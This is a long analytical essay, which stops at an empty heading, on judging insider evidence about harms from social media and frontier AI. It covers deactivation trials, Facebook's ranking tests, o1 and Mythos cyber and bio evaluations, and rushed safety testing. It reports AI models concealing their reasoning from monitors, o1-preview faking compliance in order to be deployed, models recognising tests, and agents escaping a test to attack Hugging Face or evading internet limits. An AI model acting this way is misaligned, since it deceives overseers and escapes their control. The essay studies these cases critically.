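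An average also does not show how the benefit is distributed. The average would be the same if everyone improved by 0.06 standard deviations or if six people in a hundred improved by a whole standard deviation and the rest stayed the same. The second case would matter a great deal to those six people.

Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts the effect of deactivating Facebook at 15% of that of an average psychological intervention, and the effect of deactivating Instagram at 22%. It seems to have swapped the two figures, since the Facebook effect was larger. With the figures exchanged, both imply that an average intervention improves mood by about 0.27 standard deviations. Deactivation would then do about a fifth as much good as treatment, and it requires only giving up the app. However, people who left Facebook knew less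 about current events, according to Nieman Lab.

Commentators have read this evidence in opposite ways. Reason concluded that the study found little evidence that social media hurts its users. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, counts the benefits of reduced use as one of several lines of evidence that social media substantially raises the risk of anxiety and depression. The election experiments alone do not fully support either position, because they detected a small average harm, and only in the people and period studied.

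### One person quitting and everyone joining

The debate about teenagers concerns a larger change than giving up one app for a few weeks. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) identifies three differences between what the usual experiments test and the claim that social media has damaged a generation's mental health.

Most experiments don't directly test the claim that joining social media causes harm, because they measure the effect of quitting. Felton imagines a girl who has learned over two years of use to compare herself constantly with others. Three weeks away may do little to break the habit. A boy who joins for the first time might pick up the same habit in three weeks, so joining could do more harm than a short break can undo.

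The experiments are also short. A three-year break might help more than a three-week one, though Felton accepts that the benefit could fade as people get used to life without the app.

Felton considers scale the most important difference. When one teenager quits, her friends stay, so she may miss their plans, see the same posts on their phones, and be affected by their moods. If they all left together, she would escape those effects too. An experiment that assigns individuals can't measure what happens when a whole group leaves. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign entire groups, such as schools, so that friends quit together.

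Felton does not claim that the wider harm is large, and he accepts that economic conditions may also have hurt teenagers. He argues that small effects in individual experiments are poor evidence against a large effect of mass adoption. That seems right, but the small effects are not evidence for a large one either. Most of the research also comes from the United States and Western Europe. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, from a social media research centre at New York University, describes plans for a worldwide trial after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

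### The 2018 ranking change

A platform can avoid the expectation problem by changing how it ranks posts for some users without telling them. The best-known ranking dispute in the Facebook records began in January 2018, when the company changed its News Feed to favour posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

The Wall Street Journal reported the scoring system in 2021. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to the relationship between the people involved. It also boosted posts that its software predicted long chains of users would pass on.

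Facebook staff soon heard that the formula rewarded anger. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had made their posts more negative because of it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. The parties knew their own tactics, but they may also have been glad to blame Facebook for them. Facebook had introduced the formula across the platform, so its staff could not compare these parties with others still working under the old one.

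Later tests gave better evidence. When staff reduced the boost for civic and health posts, less false content spread. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. After presenting the idea to Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing it but that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a significant drop in interaction among users.

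In at least one case, Facebook found that it could reduce harmful content without losing engagement. The Washington Post reported that the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity did not fall.

These tests are good evidence that the ranking formula affected what people saw, but they don't show whether it made users angrier or led them to believe more falsehoods. They are also limited by their scale, as Felton describes. If Facebook tries a new formula on a small share of its users, a political party still has a strong incentive to write for the rest, who see posts ranked by the old one. The test would show how the formula selects among existing posts, but it would miss most of the formula's effect on what parties write.

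## Capability evaluations as evidence of danger

The measurements that AI insiders cite are mostly capability evaluations, in which laboratory staff test what a model can do and then argue from the result to what might happen outside the laboratory. They rely on this inference because they can't study a future catastrophe the way a platform can study its effect on users, by paying people to leave its service and measuring whether they feel better.

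### One evaluation from start to finish

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. OpenAI (2024) describes in the system card how its staff tested whether the model could help someone break into computer systems.

The evaluators could not let the model attack a real company, so they substituted more than a hundred "capture the flag" challenges from hacking competitions, which ranged from high-school to professional level. In each, a contestant has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system.

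The testers then tried to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, because failure with poor tools is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. OpenAI gave o1-preview a standard set of hacking tools and 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. It also tested versions without the final safety training, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

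A challenge counted as solved if any of the 12 attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^12. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would solve about 46% of such challenges. This scoring method suits an assessment of danger because attackers can often try again, but it doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

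By this measure, o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. Most of its solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. When one challenge failed to start, a version of the model got the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test's set-up. OpenAI considered this benign, but a score that includes such cases partly measures skills the testers did not intend to measure.

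OpenAI then compared the results with the four risk levels in its safety framework, from low to critical. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and uses its judgment to choose a level. It rated o1-preview low on cybersecurity. Under the rules of the time, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or below. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders can't tell from the test scores whether leaders overruled the group.

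The scores above come from a near-final version of o1-preview. The final version solved 43.0% of the high-school challenges and 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI disclosed these results and kept the low rating, but the professional score had almost tripled between the two versions.

### From a test result to an injury

Several more things have to be true before a model's success in a test leads to harm. Someone must intend to use the model for an attack and have access to it, which depends on whether the developer has released it, how well its safeguards work and whether anyone can steal it. The model's skill has to carry over from the test to real-world conditions, and the defences have to fail. The model also has to give the attacker something that a search engine, a textbook or existing software would not, which evaluators call "uplift".

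If these five conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. But even a much smaller chance per person could make a widely available model seriously dangerous, because so many people could try.

Some AI insiders worry instead that a model will act against its instructions. This could cause harm without anyone intending it. Such a model can be dangerous even before its release, because the company that runs it has already given it access to computers.

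### What William Saunders added to OpenAI's results

William Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter, worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years. He resigned in February 2024, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. On 17 September, five days after the date on the o1 system card, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called o1 the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

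OpenAI had published that finding itself and rated the model's biological risk as medium. Saunders left out OpenAI's statements that the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal, and that the models did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat because the models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills.

His warning therefore sounded worse than OpenAI's finding, but OpenAI had little evidence for its reassurance about non-experts. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company was still developing a hands-on laboratory test when it released the model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) This lack of evidence mattered because a "high" rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before release.

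Saunders's other example was an international computer science competition he had trained for in high school. He said OpenAI's new system had leapt from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. This result also came from OpenAI, and he again didn't mention its conditions. A version of o1 with extra training for the contest placed in the 49th percentile under the contest's rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It reached a gold-medal score only when OpenAI relaxed the rules.

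Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before it announced o1, and neither claim depends on his word. Press coverage could obscure this. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* presented the biology finding as an example Saunders gave, without mentioning that OpenAI had published it.

He testified from first-hand knowledge that, for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. If that is true, it weakens every safeguard that relies on controlling who can use a model. Internal security records could confirm it, but the only document he appended to his written testimony was the Right to Warn letter. He also accused OpenAI of putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing, a claim about the company's process that capability scores cannot settle.

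### A simulated attack on a company network

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation called "The Last Ones" to test that ability. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

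The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 for Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Scores were still rising at the token limit, so the model could probably do better with more computing power.

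In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, with a success rate of about 45%, a gap of at least three successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

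The main finding, that the model can complete the whole attack in this simulation, does not depend on the exact success rate. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time.

That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failures. The testers told the model to attack and gave it a starting point inside the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

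Researchers at the policy institute RAND also recommend tests with active defenders. But RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model took advantage of the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system. Real systems only partly repaired after an attack may therefore be easier targets than fresh simulations.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* summarises some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence against the test results, because safeguards, good defences or a shortage of willing attackers could also explain it.

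### Novices in a biology laboratory

The UK test compared models with one another, but it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A randomized trial can do that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the kind of hands-on test that OpenAI lacked in 2024, using later models. (LLM stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.)

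Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in, and nobody taught them the methods. The models ran without the developers' safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

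The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a large reduction or with more than a doubling, and do not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 350 people in each group.

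The participants' partial progress suggests a modest benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of 22 smaller steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact, so it is less reliable than the main outcome.

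AI help made a much larger difference in tests on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Several models were available in both studies, so newer AI does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that people can't easily learn manual skills from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

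The trial still doesn't settle what models can do in late 2026. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only partway through. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may get better at questioning them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often outperformed the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Biology is a different field, but if models are improving even half as fast there, results more than a year old may be badly out of date.

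Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also did not measure help for experts, the subject of OpenAI's 2024 finding. However, it may overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which a real attacker would have to do alone.

| Condition for harm | AI Security Institute, network attack | Hong and colleagues, laboratory trial |
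|---|---|---|
| Attackers have access to the model | Assumed | Assumed, with safety filters off |
| Someone intends harm | Assumed: testers told the model to attack | Not studied |
| The skill carries over to real conditions | Partly: a full chain of steps, but in a simulation and from inside the network | Partly: real laboratory work, but separate tasks with materials provided |
| Defences fail | Not tested | Not studied |
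| The model adds to existing tools | Compared only with other models | Measured against internet access alone |

### Claims about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the story, the sources said some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors.

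The sources linked the problem to training. According to Business Today, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and more capable models get better at earning the reward in unintended ways, including by bypassing safety restrictions. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this behavior, so misleading reasoning would remove one of their main checks. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

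Two dozen sources make it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. But Axios described them as people who knew about internal discussions, which could include people who had heard about a test without seeing its results. If twenty people read the same internal memo, their accounts are good evidence that the memo exists, but don't amount to twenty separate observations of a model.

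How often a model deceives also matters. In 2024 OpenAI had a second model check o1-preview's reasoning and answers on about 100,000 artificial prompts, and it flagged 0.8% of the answers as deceptive. Nearly half of those were false answers that o1-preview seemed to know were false, such as invented references. In an earlier trial on a small set of examples, the checking model had been right 92% of the time. Since it flagged only 0.8% of all answers in the main run, it cannot have wrongly flagged 8% of the honest ones, so most of its errors were probably deceptive answers that it missed. The figure is imperfect, but it gives readers some sense of scale, which they would also need to judge the newer claims.

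Outsiders can compare the sources' account with what the companies have acknowledged. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time for safety work. It also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system gained limited internet access, Infobae reports. Anthropic said that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to strengthen security, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes company reports from July and October in which internal models exceeded their instructions, though Anthropic said its incidents had limited impact.

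Delays are costly in a competitive market, so these decisions make it more credible that staff had found serious problems, but they do not confirm that models concealed their reasoning. OpenAI also had not stopped releasing models altogether. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios story.

Researchers can also test the companies' released models. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the original GPT-6 Astra, then new, was better at avoiding monitoring. If independent testers find the same, the claim about its unreleased successors becomes more plausible, but a successor could behave better or worse.

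Outsiders can easily check some claims about an unreleased model without access to it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. The communities behind Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, and its mathematics library said they had verified it. Anyone with the proof can check it again, but it is evidence only of the model's mathematical ability. An outsider checking whether a model misrepresented its reasoning would need the reasoning, a record of what the model did and preferably the model itself.

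### Outside evaluators and models that recognise tests

Outside evaluators can get that access before a release. For o1, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. METR had an earlier version of the model from 26 August 2024, received o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. The model did no better than the best public model on METR's tasks. But METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because small changes to the software around it had raised its scores substantially and many of its failures looked fixable.

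An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to play down a bad result, and can publish its own methods. But it still depends on the developer for access, and its findings apply to the version it received. The UK institute tested a version of Mythos Preview in April, and a newer version with the same name performed better in May.

Independent evaluators also face the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Saunders warned the Senate about systems that could hide misbehaviour until deployment, and OpenAI had just published early evidence of this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave o1-preview a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes. In one version of the scenario, the model found evidence that it would be deployed only if it complied with the developers. In the other, it found evidence that it was already deployed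 with little oversight. In the first version, o1-preview sometimes followed the developers' wishes and wrote that it was doing so to be deployed and pursue its own goal later.

Apollo had strongly pushed the model to pursue that goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use. Apollo also believed o1-preview was incapable of catastrophic deception, though it said its tests could not definitively rule out that capability.

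If a model can recognise when it is being tested, passing the test is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use, and that a test exposes 90% of dangerous models. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. But suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well. The test would then expose only 18% of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the chance only from 20% to about 17%.

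A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This weakens alarming results much less than reassuring ones, because a model that misbehaves in a test has still shown that it can. It also matters less for tests of dangerous skills than for tests of behaviour, unless the model deliberately underperforms. To find out how a model behaves outside tests, evaluators would need records of its ordinary use, and only the company has those for an unreleased model.

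## Claims that safety testing was rushed or warnings ignored

Several insiders at OpenAI have said that the company rushed its tests or overruled staff who objected. These are process claims, meaning they allege that a company skipped, shortened or overruled a safety step, whatever the outcome. They are easier to check than forecasts such as extinction warnings, which critics say nobody can verify or falsify, as Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* reports. A week of testing leaves messages, computer logs and a dated approval for launch. An investigator can compare these with the company's own safety framework, which some statutes now make binding.

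Claims about safety testing are easiest to check when a company's rules require a specific step. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article about the months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board had learned of a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft. Approval records would settle whether the breach took place. Complaints that testing was rushed are harder to settle. A framework may require a test without specifying how long it should take, so a company could follow every rule and still test badly.

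Showing that a test was hurried also doesn't prove that the product was dangerous. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, that a careful test misses 10% of those, and that a hurried test misses 40%. Hurried testing would let through 20 dangerous models, four times as many as the five that careful testing would let through, but nearly all the models that passed either test would be safe.

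### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that handles voice and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said, in a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet the launch date. The testers finished in a week. "We basically failed at the process," one said. All three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, and the article cites no internal schedule or test record.

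A fourth anonymous source, a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, defended the tests but confirmed the timetable. He said a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed", and that afterwards the team said, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said it would allow more time in future. By the time the article appeared, there was therefore little dispute about how long the testing had taken, only about whether a week was enough.

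The detail that attracted most attention was that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One source complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". This is weaker evidence of rushed testing than it sounds. The team's representative said that he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. With such a plan, the company could schedule the launch and the party before deciding which version to release. The team had also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities.

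The fallback could only work if the results arrived before the launch, and a later report casts doubt on that. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, cite a source who said the safety teams had nine days, worked 20 hours or more a day, and pleaded with Murati for more time. Murati said the date could not move. According to their sources, OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's developer conference on 14 May. The safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe, but the testers had not entirely finished or verified their work when it launched.

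The source said that after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's views or get them to act. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium", the highest level at which its rules allowed a release. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the later tests caused the higher scores, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

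The reply about the flawed method addresses the dispute and could well be right, but the reply about safe use does not address it, because a launch can turn out well even if the tests were unfinished. An auditor would need the scorecard sent to the Safety Advisory Group and records of when each test ended and when leaders approved the launch. The team had warned the advisory group that it would have little time to study the results, so the time it had before approval matters as much as the length of the testing. To settle the persuasion rating, the auditor could repeat both sets of tests on a stored copy of the launch version.

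Many of the employees who objected expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new testing procedure as an afterthought. Doing so would matter more with a later model that might not pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that managers may simply have thought the dangers of current models were exaggerated. However, OpenAI did delay the model's voice feature for further safety tests.

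### From months to days

OpenAI's promise of more time soon came into question when it released o1-preview in September 2024. Kahn and colleagues reported that many staff thought the model was not ready, but that Altman pushed for a quick launch to impress investors. Much of this account comes from one anonymous source. OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations".

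The source also said that the team refining o1's answers was still at work after the launch. The o1 system card partly supports the idea that testing and development overlapped, since OpenAI's main hacking scores came from a near-final version. The card also shows that METR had only six days with o1-preview, so the evidence of limited time for that part of the testing is public and does not depend on an anonymous source.

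In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and published no internal schedule. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023, and one said that testing revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI conceded that the time had shrunk but attributed this to more efficient, partly automated testing.

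Both accounts could be true, because the length of a testing period is a poor measure of effort. Four people working for six months and a hundred people working for one week each do about a hundred weeks of work in total. Software can also take an hour to run a set of questions that once took a team several days. But automation helps most with tests that already exist. If testers need two months of trial and error to notice an unexpected ability, a larger team may not find it in a week.

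An auditor could compare the launches directly if the company supplied, for each one, the hours of human testing, the number of automated attempts, the exact version tested, and the date on which testers found each problem. If testers found most problems early and none in the final days, they had probably stopped at a reasonable point. If they were still finding serious problems on the last day, more time would probably have turned up others.

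### Emails before the 2026 incidents

The complaints about GPT-4o and o1 concerned products that OpenAI was about to release. In 2026 testing itself became dangerous when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September 2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

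This claim has better support than the earlier ones because the reporters saw the messages. However, the article paraphrases the emails without giving their dates or full wording, so it is hard for readers to judge how specific the warning was. A warning that agents in a named test could reach the internet unobserved would have given executives much more to act on than a general statement that monitoring needed improvement.

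The word "ignored" in the headline is also not quite accurate. According to the article, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said that no new security protocols followed. The executives thus overruled the warning to keep to the schedule. That makes it harder for them to claim they were unaware of the concern, but it does not show whether their decision was unreasonable given what they knew.

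OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. In his published comments, he neither confirmed nor disputed the email exchange.

Named outside security researchers described a similar reception. Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron said OpenAI's staff seemed angry when his team showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer later apologised, and the company paid the team $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation said his report of a serious flaw languished until he contacted friends at OpenAI. The company then fixed the flaw. These accounts make it more believable that OpenAI was slow to respond to warnings, but they concern its office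 software and products, not the monitoring of its tests.

It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time, which supports the employees' complaint. But monitoring only helps if the model is then stopped. In September, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically as it should have, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

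To settle the matter, an auditor would need the complete email threads, the monitoring settings for the test from which the agents escaped, and any record of what the employees wanted changed. The auditor could then check whether that change would have covered the test and alerted someone in time to intervene.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, four days after the Times report, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Unlike the employees in the press reports, he gave his name and had seen many launches from the same position.

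Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that Robinson was not a programmer or data scientist. He led the people who explained the technical teams' work to the public. His background limits what he can say about why a model misbehaved, but it matters less for his main argument, which is about how the company works. He was sceptical of talk of catastrophe when he took the job, so he probably didn't join looking for proof of it.

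Robinson mainly objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. He argues that trial and error guarantees some errors, and that these become more harmful as models become more capable. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared AI laboratories with airports, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake.

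If one safeguard fails once in 100 uses, two independent ones will both fail only once in 10,000. But if the same hurried team set up both, they may fail for the same reason, and the second then adds little protection. This is probably why Robinson writes more about culture than about particular rules. A rule can require a second safeguard, but that safeguard won't be independent if everyone who checks it is under the same pressure.

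Robinson's evidence consists largely of incidents that the companies had already disclosed: the attack on Hugging Face, the failed shutdown, and Anthropic's accidental switching off of safeguards. He called the failures "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". The facts are therefore mostly undisputed, but it is Robinson's judgment that they come from a lasting habit rather than a few separate mistakes.

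One claim in Robinson's essay was new to outsiders. In a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Personnel records could quickly confirm or refute this. If true, it shows that OpenAI lacked this kind of expertise, but not that its methods were worse.

He also told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that OpenAI kept training and deploying models while publishing warnings about them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). This is a serious criticism, but not by itself an allegation that the company broke its rules, which allow it to release a risky model with good enough safeguards. An auditor would have to look for a launch where a required safeguard was missing or the Safety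 Advisory Group had objected.

OpenAI rejected Robinson's description of its safety practices. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* quotes Pusateri saying the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". He also listed work on security, outside evaluation and real-time monitoring. The article also says OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August and divided the work among other teams. An auditor would want to know who now has the authority to delay a launch.

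Some of Robinson's peers responded more favourably. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices adequate a year earlier no longer prevented serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thought that companies should learn from real use, but said that releasing a product with known flaws often speeds up the release but not the learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" disagreed, arguing that if further scaling has become too dangerous, iterative deployment is how the industry found out. That defence works for small, reversible failures but doesn't answer Robinson's worry about an irreversible loss of control.

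### Hindsight and the warnings nobody counts

Reporters looked for earlier warnings after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a large company with many safety staff, they were likely to find some. Suppose employees send 50 warnings in a year, each about one of 20 areas picked at random, such as monitoring, passwords or biological risk. If something then goes wrong in one of these areas, there is a 92% chance that at least one warning was about that area, even though the employees were only guessing.

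Judging how reliable the warnings were requires knowing how many were made and how many preceded no incident. No company has published such a count. The known cases include warnings that managers heeded and warnings they ignored, both with and without a later incident, but these cases are few and became public for different reasons.

| | An incident followed | No such incident is known |
|---|---|---|
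| Managers did not act on the warning, or not enough | Emails about monitoring, 2026 | Requests for more time to test GPT-4o, 2024 |
| Managers acted | New safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, which a model got past in September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 |

GPT-4o belongs in the right-hand column only for the catastrophic risks that the hurried tests covered. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, which Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). That entry raises another difficulty, because if nothing goes wrong, nobody will be able to tell whether the delay prevented an incident. A company that heeds good warnings will therefore rarely be able to show that it prevented harm, even though the harm from rejecting them will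 sometimes make the news.

Some of the companies' own warnings have also had little effect. In 2019 OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. Two students matched its performance within months, according to The Decoder, and far more capable models are now freely available.

Even a complete record might not show whether haste causes incidents. Suppose that six of the 12 launches Robinson worked on were hurried, and that two of those six, but none of the others, led to serious trouble. Even if trouble struck at random, both cases would fall among the hurried launches about 23% of the time. Near misses would be more useful because there are more of them. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from errors that a second check caught, and an AI company could similarly log every objection, the decision on it and what happened next.

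The missing count matters less when the question is whether executives should have acted. A warning can deserve a response even if it is probably wrong. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the warning is right, L is the loss that acting would avert if it is, and C is the cost of acting. If one warning in 50 proves right, a delay costing $10 million is worthwhile if it would avert a loss of more than $500 million. Executives who dismissed 50 warnings, 49 of them false, may therefore have made a bad decision even though they were right about most of the warnings.

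An investigator can reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers the emails, the test plans and the cost of the proposed delay without telling them what happened next. If most of them would have paused the test, the case against the executives doesn't depend on the attack. The reviewers should also see warnings that no incident followed, mixed in with the others. At present, only the companies and their staff can supply those warnings. Staff who do so without permission risk dismissal. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information.

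## Insiders' forecasts and how they can be scored

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he warned about the future rather than complaining about a particular launch. An investigator can settle a dispute over a week of testing by reading logs and emails, but company records cannot show in advance whether a forecast will come true. Outsiders can still judge forecasters by their track records if the forecasts are precise enough to score.

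### Jacob Coxon's resignation

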